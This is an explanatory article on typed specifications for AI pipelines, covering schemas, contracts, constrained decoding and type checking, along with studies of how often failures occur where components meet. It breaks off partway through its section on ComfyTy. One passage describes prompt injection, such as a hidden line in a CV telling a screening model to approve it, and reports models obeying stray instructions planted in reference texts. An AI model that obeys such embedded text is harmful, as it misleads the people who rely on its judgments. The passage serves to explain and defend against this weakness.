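# Typed specifications for AI pipelines: checking handoffs, uncertainty marks and safety constraints across composition

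## What is a typed specification of an AI pipeline?

An AI pipeline is a system of components in which the output of one becomes the input of another. A component can be a call to a language model, a search over documents, an ordinary program, an external tool or a person who approves a step. Much deployed AI has this form, including retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents for a question and a model answers from them. A typed specification describes, in a form that a program can check, what each component accepts, what it returns and which conditions must hold across the connections between components. Compilers apply the same idea when they reject code that passes a date to a function that takes a number.

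### A policy assistant in five components

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows one question through an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. The question is whether a staff member can approve a laptop-purchase exception for a contractor under the travel budget policy. The search returns passages about employee thresholds and very little about contractors. The system then has to decide whether to search again or draft an answer from limited evidence, and later whether the answer can be sent or needs a human reviewer.

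Stripped down, the assistant needs five components. The Retriever searches the policy documents, the Ranker keeps the best few passages, and the Writer, a language model, drafts an answer from them. The Checker, probably a model too, compares each claim in the draft with the passages. The Sender, which is ordinary code, delivers the result. Each has a one-line signature, with the inputs before the arrow and the output after it:

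```
Retriever : Question → Passages
Ranker    : Question × Passages → Passages
Writer    : Question × Passages → Draft
Checker   : Draft × Passages → CheckedDraft
Sender    : CheckedDraft × Recipient → Receipt
```

The Writer takes a question and a list of passages and returns a draft. Two safety constraints apply to the assistant as a whole. No passage marked internal may reach a recipient outside the company, such as the contractor, and any claim without a supporting passage must be marked unconfirmed when it reaches the reader.

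Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, put this kind of system into mathematics. Their pipeline is a graph, and each component in it is a function. The function takes one value from every component that feeds it and returns a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output. If Δ(Draft) stands for all the probability distributions over drafts, the Writer becomes

$$\text{Writer} : \text{Question} \times \text{Passages} \to \Delta(\text{Draft})$$

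The Δ means that the same question and passages can produce different drafts. The type restricts all of them without determining which one is produced.

### The basic terms

A type describes the values allowed at an input or output. Passages and Recipient are both types. A schema declares the fields within a type. A passage might have an identifier, a text, a source document and an audience, which is either public or internal. A Draft is a list of claims, each with its wording and the identifiers of the passages that support it. A CheckedDraft also marks each claim as confirmed or unconfirmed. Richer schemas also relate fields to one another. For example, a schema can require that every identifier cited in a Draft belong to a passage the Writer received. This condition catches invented citations, which a schema that required only a list of identifiers would accept.

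A refinement type narrows a type by a condition, such as "at most five passages". The Retriever finds passages by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers that a small model called an encoder computes from a text. It needs a refinement type something like "a vector of length 1,024 made by encoder E". If someone swaps in a new encoder that also produces 1,024 numbers and forgets to re-encode the documents, the search still runs but returns the wrong passages.

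Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, describe a mismatch that ComfyUI, a popular tool for connecting image-generation models, does not catch. Its editor compares only type names, so it blocks a connection from an IMAGE to a LATENT (a compressed image) but allows one between any two LATENTs. They decoded one model family's compressed image with another family's decoder. Both formats have four channels, so the run finished without an error, but the picture's colours were corrupted. Their checker, ComfyTy, adds the model family to the type.

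Some of these conditions can be checked statically, before the pipeline runs, such as whether the Ranker's output type matches the Writer's input type. Others need a runtime check on actual values, such as whether tonight's search came back empty or whether this recipient works for the company. ComfyTy separates the two kinds of check. It accepts a workflow if some choice of the still-unknown values would satisfy every condition, and it reports what remains to be checked at run time, for example that two images loaded from disk match in size before a later step blends them.

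Components join in two basic ways. In sequential composition the output of one feeds the next. In parallel composition two components work on the same input and their outputs form a pair. Liu (2026), in *$\lambda_A$*, a small formal language for building agents, writes the first as λx. g(f(x)) and the second as λx. ⟨f(x), g(x)⟩. Even the policy assistant needs both right at the start. The Ranker cannot simply follow the Retriever, because it wants the question as well as the passages, and the Retriever returns only passages. The fix is to run the Retriever in parallel with a step that hands the question on unchanged, and then to feed the pair to the Ranker:

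```
(keep | Retriever) >> Ranker : Question → Passages
```

The result has the Retriever's signature, so as far as types go, a designer can add or remove ranking without changing anything downstream. *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination* (Waites, 2026) uses this as the basis of modular design in a language called plumbing. In plumbing, a composition of components is itself a component, which a team can test alone and then use inside a larger one.

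A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs or environment with a guarantee that holds when the assumption does. The Writer's contract might assume at most five passages, all from policies in force, and guarantee that each claim lists the passages it rests on. If the Ranker sends a passage from a policy that lapsed last year, the Writer's guarantee no longer applies, and the search for the fault should start upstream. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes an enterprise assistant built along these lines. Rule-based code decides which sources and claims are eligible, and a live language model may only phrase the answer. The model's output must satisfy the same contract as the output of a template program that uses no model, and the system logs any contract errors and whether it fell back.

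These ideas are much older than language models. Compilers were already checking types when Hoare introduced the notation P{Q}R in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* in 1969. It means that if the precondition P holds before program Q starts, the postcondition R will hold if Q finishes. His rule for two consecutive steps is that P{Q₁}R₁ and R₁{Q₂}R together imply P{Q₁;Q₂}R, so the first step must establish what the second needs. This rule doesn't account for programs that run at the same time and can alter each other's data partway through. In 1983, Jones therefore added two conditions in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*. A rely-condition states what interference a program may assume from others, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference it may cause. In 2001, Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger brought the order of events into the interface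 with interface automata. In Henzinger's lecture slides, *Interface-based Design 3*, a division function whose divisor must not be zero constrains the caller's data, while a file that the caller must open before reading constrains the order of the caller's steps. Hoare (2003) wrote in *Assertions* that strong enough assertions give the programmers on each side of an interface everything they need to know about the other side, even before anyone writes the code.

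A checker is sound if everything it accepts has the property it checks for. Soundness always depends on assumptions. Ma and colleagues prove that in a workflow ComfyTy accepts, no component with a schema will fail with a compatibility error, provided that the values arriving at run time jointly satisfy the conditions and that every schema is faithful. A schema is faithful if, whenever the inputs have the declared types, the component runs without a compatibility error and returns outputs of the declared types. An overly strict schema is still faithful, but it makes the checker reject some pipelines that would have worked. The checker misses real faults when a schema is too loose to be faithful.

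A soundness theorem can also guarantee very little. Liu gives a machine-checked proof that a well-typed agent program either yields a value of its declared type or stops at a failed guard, a runtime test that the designer has put on some value. But a model call in this language has the type "string to string", so unless someone adds a guard, the theorem guarantees only that the Writer's output is text.

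### Three questions, three answers

A specification of the policy assistant can settle three different questions, and a yes to one of them is weak evidence on the others.

Does each output fit the next input? The signatures and schemas above are enough to answer this, and they pass.

The signatures can't show whether uncertainty stays marked. The Sender takes a CheckedDraft and returns a receipt, but a Sender that prints each claim and discards the status field has the same signature. The reader would then see an unsupported claim about contractor laptops in the same plain type as everything else. Xia and colleagues warn that if the software drops a signal of doubt between two components, no human process further along can restore it.

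All five components can satisfy their signatures while the pipeline as a whole breaks the rule about internal passages, for example by sending the contractor a reworded internal pricing rule. The audience field belongs to the passage, and neither Draft nor CheckedDraft has one. The Sender therefore receives the recipient and the passages each claim cites, but not whether those passages are internal. It could look them up, but the Writer may also have used a passage without citing it. Preventing this requires either extra information that travels with the data or an earlier restriction, such as a Retriever that never fetches internal passages for an outside recipient. That restriction would require changing the Retriever's signature, because its input does not currently include who is asking.

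### Why a language model is hard to specify

The Writer gives different drafts on different days. The usual remedy is to set the temperature to zero. Temperature is the parameter that controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). Liu restricts the formal system to temperature zero and assumes that each call then returns one fixed string. Measurements don't support that assumption. Nilayam and Nayak ran identical inputs repeatedly through a production pipeline at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. In 92.4% of the comparisons some component's output differed, and in 12.9% the pipeline took a different path. The larger figure counts any change of wording, and the pipeline also searched the web, where results can change between runs. Still, the models themselves seem to cause much of this variation, judging by a second test on a public question-answering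 chain with fixed passages. The first model call in that chain receives only the question, yet it produced a measurably different search query in 1,344 of 1,500 comparisons.

The token probabilities themselves shift from run to run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the shifts are negligible for tokens with a probability near 1 and large for those between 0.2 and 0.8. It also reports that the shifts can significantly affect the text when the temperature is above zero. An agent's answers also vary if it keeps a conversation history, because each answer depends on everything that came before. Waites concludes that an agent can't sensibly be modeled as a pure function, whose output depends only on its input. He treats it as a sealed process and types only the messages that go in and out.

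The text itself causes a different problem. A type checker treats the body of a passage as a string of data, but the Writer may read it as an instruction. Databases once had the same weakness, which is now largely fixed because programmers can send user input in a separate slot that the engine never executes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix doesn't work for language models because they only predict the next token in a sequence, with no boundary between instructions and data. For example, a job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. David C suspects that nobody will ever fully fix this, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

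A model can mistake source text for instructions even without an attacker, because company documents are full of leftovers such as "(revise this paragraph)". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) planted three harmless remarks of this sort in each reference text, and passed a model only if it did the task it was given, kept the format intact and ignored all three. Among the Qwen3 models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 65.97% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Reasoning first helped the largest model and hurt many of the smaller ones. No proprietary model tested was fully robust, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those models are a year old now and newer ones may well do better, but a specification cannot simply assume that the Writer will ignore instructions it finds in a passage.

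A compiler reads the body of an ordinary function and checks that it returns what the signature declares. Ma and colleagues did something similar by hand, proving all 147 of their schemas faithful by following each component's code. The Writer can't be checked this way for "every claim rests on the passages it cites", because it has no code to follow for that property, only its weights and a prompt in English. Designers therefore declare the type they want and test each reply against it. In BAML, a language for declaring such types, the parser also repairs replies that don't quite fit.

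This shifts the effort to the boundaries between components, where Nowaczyk (2025) thinks it belongs. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, he argues that reliability comes chiefly from how designers divide a system and constrain the connections between its parts. In his imagined example, an agent manages the batteries of a vehicle fleet. Its planning model may propose nonsensical commands, but a router refuses any command of the wrong type, and a mismatch halts the action and calls a human. He argues from design and gives no measurements, and the argument covers only nonsensical commands that have the wrong type.

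An output can fit its schema and still be wrong. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) includes a sample evaluation report for a component that summarises support tickets and rates their urgency from P1 downwards. After a switch to a newer model, 99.1% of the replies still fit the schema, compared with 99.8% before. But agreement with the scoring rubric fell from 97.4% to 91.2%, and the component rated nine P1 tickets as P2. The parser could not catch this error because P2 is a permitted value. A Checker that writes "confirmed" beside an unsupported claim would also pass.

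## How often do AI pipelines fail where components meet?

In published counts, mismatches between components make up 8% to 28% of reported problems. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers chose to count. These shares show how common mismatches are relative to other reported problems, but not how often a given pipeline fails when it runs.

### Every report about one image tool

The largest count covers ComfyUI, the image-generation tool from the previous section. Ma and colleagues collected all 10,134 issues and discussion threads in its GitHub repository and had a language model (deepseek-v4-flash) label them by a fixed written rubric. They were looking for "semantic composition failures", their term for cases where a workflow passes ComfyUI's check of type names but its components don't fit together.

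Of the 753 failures found where components meet, 724 came from the issue tracker. They make up 8.3% of all issues there and 20.9% of the 3,467 issues that describe a failed run. The second figure is more useful for someone asking what goes wrong when a pipeline runs, because most issues don't describe a failed run. The discussion forum added only 29 failures, since most threads there are questions about how to use the tool. Mismatched model families, such as an add-on for one family attached to a model from another, figure in 421 of the 753 failures. Wrong sizes or channel counts figure in 220, and values sent along the wrong path in 157. These counts overlap because one failure can have several labels.

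No human checked these labels. Four other models, three of them from other developers, relabelled a random sample of 1,583 reports. On the 985 issues in that sample, their agreement with the original labels was 0.71 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raw agreement was 95% to 97%, but this is less informative because a labeller that never found such a failure would still have agreed 90% of the time. The strictest of the four models found failures in 6.7% of the sampled issues and the original labeller in 9.8%, so a stricter labeller might cut the census count by about a third. The models could also agree and all be wrong, and Ma and colleagues accept that their check can't rule this out.

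### Failures that raise no error

In 237 of the 753 cases (31.5%), the failure was silent, meaning the run finished normally but the output was wrong. Ma and colleagues give an example with a LoRA, a small file of weight adjustments that gives an image model a particular style. They applied a LoRA made for the SDXL model family to an SD1.5 model. Of the 2,364 blocks of numbers in the file, 486 happened to match layers with the same names, so the file loaded and the run completed. The picture looked much like one made without the LoRA, and the user got no warning that most of the file had gone unused.

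People can miss such failures even when they are looking for them. In a later test by the same researchers, five students inspected a workflow that fed an outline drawing to a component trained on depth maps. They also saw notes on each model file and the resulting picture of a cat. Three students said nothing was wrong.

Silent failures also last longer than crashes. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incident reports from systems with at least two interacting AI components, 97 from the trackers and public post-mortems of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company deployments. Two researchers coded each incident by hand and reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling differences. In 51% of the incidents, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to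 detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

One of the company incidents is the encoder swap from the previous section. A scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new encoder, text-embedding-3-small, while the software kept encoding questions with the old one, text-embedding-ada-002. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41. But a retriever returns its best few matches however poor they are, so the model kept writing fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. The same fault in the policy assistant would have given staff confident answers based on the wrong policies, while the Retriever and the Writer both appeared to work normally.

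Paul and Nandy classed 24 incidents (16.0%) as integration failures, a category that covers type, encoding and similar errors at the boundaries between components. Their explanation of their main example is wrong. They say a confidence threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 on its way from Python to TypeScript, failed a strict equality test and so dropped 23% of the results. Both languages store those two numbers as the same value, so the test would have passed. Something else must have gone wrong in that incident, and the mistake is a reason to treat the study's finer details with some caution.

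### Causes far from the symptom

In *Configuring RAG Systems*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-source RAG systems, the same kind of system as the policy assistant. They searched the issue trackers by keyword and manually selected 654 closed issues that involved a setting. They then labeled the issues by hand, with final agreement (kappa) of at least 0.73 for every set of labels. Code that didn't fit an outside model, database or encoder caused 184 issues (28%). Bugs between a system's own components caused 50 (8%), and users who combined incompatible components caused another 13 (2%).

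In a third of the issues, the symptom appeared at a different stage of the pipeline from the cause. One user of Obsidian Copilot, an assistant for personal notes, chose a mode called "Active Note" and expected the model to receive the whole note. But the software searched the note and passed on only the most similar passages. The user saw a poor answer from the model, but the cause was a misunderstanding about retrieval.

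Issues with a gap of two or more stages took a median of 161 hours to resolve, compared with 65 hours for the rest. The difference is probably real, but the figures are rough. Chen and colleagues tried five cut-offs, found a significant result with two, and reported the one with the lower p-value. The hours also include time spent waiting for a maintainer.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines faults in agent software, in which a model plans steps and calls tools. The study started from 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes in 40 repositories, after GPT-4.1 had removed items that weren't bugs. Two of the authors then hand-coded a sample of 385 faults in batches of 25. The most common root cause was a data schema mismatch, in which one component's loosely structured output reaches another that expects a strict format. It accounts for 101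 of the 361 root causes in the paper's table (28.0%). For example, a function in Haystack, a framework for building search and agent pipelines, returned None, Python's value for "nothing", to components that expected a tuple, and the run crashed.

### Why the percentages can't be pooled

An average of these shares would mean very little, because each study draws the line around boundary failures in a different place. The encoder swap, for example, isn't part of Paul and Nandy's 16.0%. They count it as a retrieval failure, under "index drift", which makes up 10.7% of their incidents. Tools that changed their schemas (5.3%) and models that changed their output format (5.3%) also sit in other categories. All of these are mismatches between components, and including them more than doubles the share. The other studies' figures are just as elastic:

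| Study | Narrow count | Wider count |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 8.3% of all issues | 20.9% of issues about failed runs |
| Paul and Nandy | 16% of incidents: integration failures | 37%, adding index drift and changed schemas or output formats |
| Chen and colleagues | 10% of configuration issues: the system's own components | 38%, adding outside models, databases and encoders |
| Shah and colleagues | 28% of root causes: schema mismatches | 65%, adding changes in libraries, model interfaces and outside services |

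Whether a failure is inside a component or between components can depend on who is looking. One of ComfyUI's built-in components handled only three channels of a compressed image and failed with every model that used sixteen. The user saw a mismatch between two components, though to the developer it was an ordinary bug in one of them.

The failure rate depends as much on the starting population as on the definition of a failure. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) reports 255 bugs that a model's behaviour triggered in the software around it. That is 8.4% of the 3,037 issues the researchers read by hand, but 0.8% of the 32,373 issues they started from.

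Public trackers also over-represent crashes, because a crash gives people something definite to report. The system crashed, hung or stopped with an error in 73% of the issues Chen and colleagues studied, and only 11% concerned poor answers. Silent failures made up 48% of those in ComfyUI's discussion forum (14 of 29) but 30.8% of those in its issue tracker. Ma and colleagues suggest that people post silent failures as questions about why their output looks wrong. When Shah and colleagues asked 145 practitioners to review their list of faults, some suggested adding semantic failures, in which the output is well formed but wrong in meaning. Paul and Nandy's company reports also fit this pattern, with 51% of incidents silent, but they come from only a few organisations.

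The labels also have different kinds of error. A model assigned every label in the ComfyUI census, while in the agent study a model only decided which items were bugs, matching human judgment on 85% of a check sample. Pooling could also count the same bug twice, since Paul and Nandy's study and the study by Shah and colleagues both used reports from AutoGen, CrewAI and Haystack.

### Which of these failures could a type express?

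Many of the individual failures in these studies are easy to classify by whether a type could have described the mismatch, though none of the studies did so. Format errors are the clearest. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CrewAI, where a manager agent passed a dictionary to a component whose schema required a string. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another from AutoGen, which sent a model provider a field that the provider's interface didn't accept.

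Dimension requirements are just as easy to declare. One ComfyUI run crashed because the model required a video width divisible by 16 and the user set one that wasn't. A specification can also declare required fields. In Letta, an agent framework, different steps built the record of an agent's state with different fields, and later steps crashed when they looked for the missing ones.

Catching version mismatches, such as the encoder swap and the LoRA case, requires a refinement type that specifies the encoder or the model family. How many failures a type can catch therefore depends on what its designer included in it.

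Two tests give rough measures of how many of these failures checking can catch. Paul and Nandy built a six-component test system, injected faults into it and found that typed interfaces removed 92% of integration failures. However, they chose the faults themselves, and integration failures are largely errors that types are good at catching. The ComfyUI test used failures that users had encountered. Ma and colleagues rebuilt 108 of these from reports, and their checker, ComfyTy, rejected 72 of them, but only 8 of the 20 silent ones.

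Type checks can't catch a mismatch between what a user wants and what the software does if the data has the right form. When someone asked the agent application evo.ninja "what can you do?", it searched the web instead of describing itself. Tan and colleagues trace this to a missing prompt for questions about the system's own abilities. A type check would have passed the question, because the search agent accepts any string. The Obsidian Copilot user's mistake is similar, because "Active Note" was a permitted setting and the software had no record of what the user expected.

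False content gets through in the same way. In 22% of Paul and Nandy's incidents, the output had the correct structure and type but the wrong meaning. The policy assistant would fail this way if the Writer said that contractors may claim a laptop but cited a real passage about employees.

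## How can a program check that one component's output fits the next?

The simplest way for a program to check a handoff is to test whether a single message has the declared fields and types. A stricter check covers relations between components, such as whether two of them use the same encoder. The strictest of the three collects every such relation in a pipeline and tests whether they can all be true at once. Stricter checks catch more faults, but someone must first write down more about each component.

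### How constrained decoding forces a reply into a schema

A developer can parse a model's reply once it is finished and ask again if it doesn't fit the schema. Constrained decoding prevents the misfit while the model is still writing. Before the first token, software compiles the schema into a grammar, which determines for any partial reply which tokens may come next. It then repeats four steps for each token:

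1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero. This step is called masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token from the new distribution and adds it to the reply.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the middle two steps as

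$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \begin{cases} P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,/\,Z_t & \text{if the grammar allows } s_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_t$ is the next token, $s_{<t}$ is the text so far and $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose the policy assistant's Checker has reached the status field for the claim that contractors qualify for a laptop exception. The schema allows "confirmed" and "unconfirmed", and for simplicity each is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "confirmed", 0.2 to "unconfirmed" and 0.3 to "partly". Masking removes "partly", so $Z$ is 0.7 and the other two probabilities rise to 0.71 and 0.29. The Sender now always gets a status it can read, but if the claim is unsupported, the chance of a wrong "confirmed" has risen from 50% to 71%. Without the mask, 30% of replies would have failed to parse and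 raised an error, so masking can replace an error with a wrong status that goes undetected. Adding a third status to the schema for partly supported claims would fix this case.

### What current tools guarantee

The large providers now offer schema-matched output as a standard feature. When OpenAI launched its version in 2024, it reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that a new model using the feature matched complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with under 40% for an older model without it.

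The guarantee has exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide, a reply may not match the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or hits its length limit. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of fixed values. If the Checker's schema allowed "Needs review", the model might return "Needs Review" with no error, and a Sender that compares exact text wouldn't recognise it.

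Both providers support only part of JSON Schema, the usual language for declaring such formats, and they support different parts:

| Condition in the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Range of a number | Yes | No |
| Length of a list | Minimum and maximum | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Yes | No |
| Optional fields | No, but a field can allow "null" | Up to 24 per request |

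A rule such as "a Draft has at most ten claims" can therefore be part of the mask with one provider, while with the other it needs a separate check afterwards. (OpenAI's fine-tuned models don't support ranges or list lengths either.)

A developer can also enforce the rule that every cited identifier must belong to a passage the Writer received, even though the passages change with each question. The schema lists the identifiers of the current passages as the only permitted values, so the model can't invent a citation, though it can still cite the wrong passage. Numbering the passages 1 to 5 for each question keeps the schema the same, which helps because both providers take extra time to compile a schema they haven't seen before.

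Large schemas remain a problem. *ExtractBench* (2026) ran 210 extractions through the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each provider rejected some schemas. On company filings, whose schema has 369 fields, none of the output was valid.

### Valid form and wrong content

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, scoring form and content separately. Without constraints, the two weakest models each produced a schema-valid reply on 11 tasks (78.6%), two others on 13 and the largest on all 14. With either of two constrained-decoding tools, Outlines and XGrammar, all five models produced schema-valid replies on every task. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average.

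Content also improved, but less. On a receipt, two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Masking allowed only numeric tokens, and the prices came out right. Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model made only the search call, with or without masking, because the schema required just one call. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

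Fourteen hand-written tasks are very few, so the percentages are rough.

### Does masking make answers worse?

Several studies have found that models reason less well when they must answer in JSON, and most attributed this to the token masking that enforces the format. Nguyen and colleagues think the main cause is the prompt and the output format, which those studies changed at the same time as the masking.

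Their proof is short. Keep the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and let $Y^*$ be the correct answer. Under masking, the probability that the model writes $Y^*$ is

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z^*}, \qquad Z^* = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T \le 1$$

where $Z^*$ multiplies together the allowed probability at each of the $T$ tokens. Dividing by a number no greater than 1 cannot lower the result, so masking never makes the correct answer less likely.

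The proof holds only if the correct answer satisfies the schema. In the Checker example, that condition fails if the right status is "partly". The proof also treats a right answer in the wrong form as wrong. That makes sense in a pipeline, where the next component can't read such an answer, but a human reader would often accept it.

The theorem also doesn't rule out an older objection, that simple masking distorts a model's distribution over answers. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites work from 2024 showing this distortion. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with A or B, and that 10% of its continuations after A are valid, compared with 90% after B. Without a mask, one in ten valid replies begins with A. With a mask, one in two does, because the software selects each token without accounting for how likely the continuations are to be valid. Masking makes valid replies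 of both kinds more likely, as the theorem requires, but it raises the probability of those beginning with A far more.

Masking did help in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. One task was to join the last letters of four names. The models reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer, with or without a mask that allowed exactly four letters. The mask raised the accuracy of six Qwen models by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Across this task and a harder version with eight names, restricting the answer to possible values improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. This only works when the designer knows something about the answer in advance.

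Where the model reasons can matter more than the mask. One 9-billion-parameter model averaged 77% when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 90% when it reasoned freely first. But another model did better inside JSON, and results varied widely with the prompt's wording. Anthropic's guide now warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, which gives designers using its models another reason to keep the reasoning outside the schema.

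Tests of whole services are less encouraging. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), with constrained decoding on, average first-attempt accuracy across all models fell by 1.9 to 3.3 points in three of the four test cases and rose in the fourth, while final accuracy rose in all four. One outlier, a model with 405 billion parameters, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on the first attempt. *ExtractBench* also found that accuracy can decline in structured mode, but that test moved the schema out of the prompt and into a separate setting, so the prompt changed as well.

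These results are compatible with the theorem, which assumes a fixed prompt. Customers of a commercial service often can't keep the prompt fixed. Anthropic, for example, adds its own formatting instructions whenever someone turns the feature on. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) therefore treats the result as a property of the model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validation together. To learn how masking affects its Writer, a team has to measure the effect in its own setup.

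### Training models inside a typed workflow

In *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades*, Lin, Peng and colleagues (2025) train the models in a pipeline to produce the right types by themselves, whereas masking leaves the models unchanged. In one of their workflows, a model turns a maths question into a written rationale and then into an arithmetic expression, which ordinary code evaluates. Each model step has its own adaptor, a small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen model. A parser checks every output and returns either an object of the declared type or an error.

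In the mathematics, an output of the wrong type simply gets a weight of zero:

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ parses as the declared type} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unlike masking, this doesn't scale the rest back up to 1. The weights of all possible runs add up to some number $Z$, which is the share of the model's probability that falls on runs where every step has the right type. For a training example, it follows that

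$$\log \tilde{p} = \log p_{\text{typed}} + \log Z$$

where $p_{\text{typed}}$ is the example's probability among well-typed runs only. Training that raises the left side therefore rewards both good answers and correct types.

The training data contain questions and final answers but none of the steps between them. The algorithm, TACSTaR, runs the workflow on a question. If the run succeeds, it trains the adaptors on the steps the workflow produced. If the run fails, a second version of the workflow also receives the correct answer and generates steps that could lead to it. The algorithm then repeats this with the improved adaptors.

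An exact method would maximise $\log p_{\text{typed}}$ alone, but that requires the gradient of $\log Z$, which takes a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues leave this term out and prove that the resulting error is at most $2G(1-Z)$, where $G$ is an upper bound on the size of the model's gradients, so the error disappears as $Z$ approaches 1. They also prove that the shortcut has the same best solution as the exact method if the best model puts all its probability on well-typed outputs. They acknowledge that a small adaptor on a hard task may not be able to do that.

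In their test on maths questions with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, $Z$ did approach 1. The share of training runs that failed to parse fell from 83.0% after the first pass through the data to 1.0% after the second. By the ninth pass, the model assigned about 99.5% of its probability to well-typed runs.

Accuracy rose as well. The main comparison is with DSPy, a framework that searches for better prompts and leaves the weights alone:

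| Task | Model | DSPy | Typed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports (FinQA) | Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 24.7% |
| Maths answered as an expression (MGSM-SymPy) | Gemma 2 27B | 57.1% | 75.9% |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | Gemma 7B | 36.5% | 62.6% |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | Qwen 3 8B | 61.5% | 63.7% |

The DSPy runs used XGrammar, so malformed output probably explains little of the gap. But training weights is a stronger method than searching for prompts, with or without types. Comparing TACSTaR with STaR, the method it builds on, is a fairer test of the types, because STaR also trains on a model's own successful reasoning but doesn't type the steps. On maths questions with the 7-billion-parameter model, STaR reached 10.5% and TACSTaR 27.3%. These models are small and well behind today's, so the gains may not carry over to models that already follow a format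 reliably.

The parser can be any program, including one that calls another model. A designer could therefore declare a type of "drafts in which every claim is supported by its cited passages" and use a judge model to classify which drafts belong to it. The Writer would then learn to produce drafts that the judge accepts, and the type would be only as reliable as the judge.

### Two encoders that don't match

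Everything so far concerns one message at a time. Some faults only appear when a program compares two components. The policy assistant's Retriever has two parts. An encoder turns the question into a vector, and a search step compares that vector with an index, which holds one vector for each passage. Their types can share a variable:

```
Encode : Question → Vector(n)
Search : Vector(n) × Index(n) → Passages
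```

The letter n can stand for any length, but it must stand for the same length everywhere in the Search line. Suppose encoder A built the index with vectors of 1,536 numbers, and someone later changed the question encoder to B, which produces vectors of 1,024. The checker gets n = 1,024 from the question and n = 1,536 from the index. These values conflict, so it rejects the pipeline before anyone asks a question.

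Now suppose that A and B both produce 1,024 numbers. The checker finds n = 1,024 twice and accepts. A miniature version with two numbers per vector shows what happens next. In encoder A, the first number measures how much a text is about laptops and the second how much it is about travel. Encoder B has them the other way round. (Real encoders have no such tidy meanings, but the numbers of two separately trained encoders don't line up either.) A question about laptops goes through B and becomes (0.1, 0.9). The search multiplies matching positions and adds the results:

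| Passage, encoded by A | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop policy | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| Travel policy | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |

The travel policy ranks first by a wide margin, so the Writer gets the wrong passage and no component reports an error. The encoder swap that went unnoticed for nine days was a fault of this kind.

To catch it, the type must also name the encoder:

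```
Encode : Question → Vector(n, e)
Search : Vector(n, e) × Index(n, e) → Passages
```

The checker now finds e = B from the question and e = A from the index, and rejects the pipeline. This works only if whoever builds the index correctly records which encoder made it. The recorded name should include a version, because an encoder can change without being renamed.

### ComfyTy: checking a whole graph

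ComfyTy, the checker that Ma and colleagues built for ComfyUI, applies the same kind of reasoning to entire workflows. Image pipelines have problems much like the encoder problem. For example, users can connect an image encoder whose vectors have 1,024 numbers to a video model that requires 1,280, and ComfyUI doesn't detect the mismatch until the models have loaded and the run crashes.

Each component has a schema with variables. Here is the one for the step that compresses an image:

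```
VAEEncode : Image(h, w, 3) × VAE(a) → Latent(h/sf(a), w/sf(a), ch(a), a)
```

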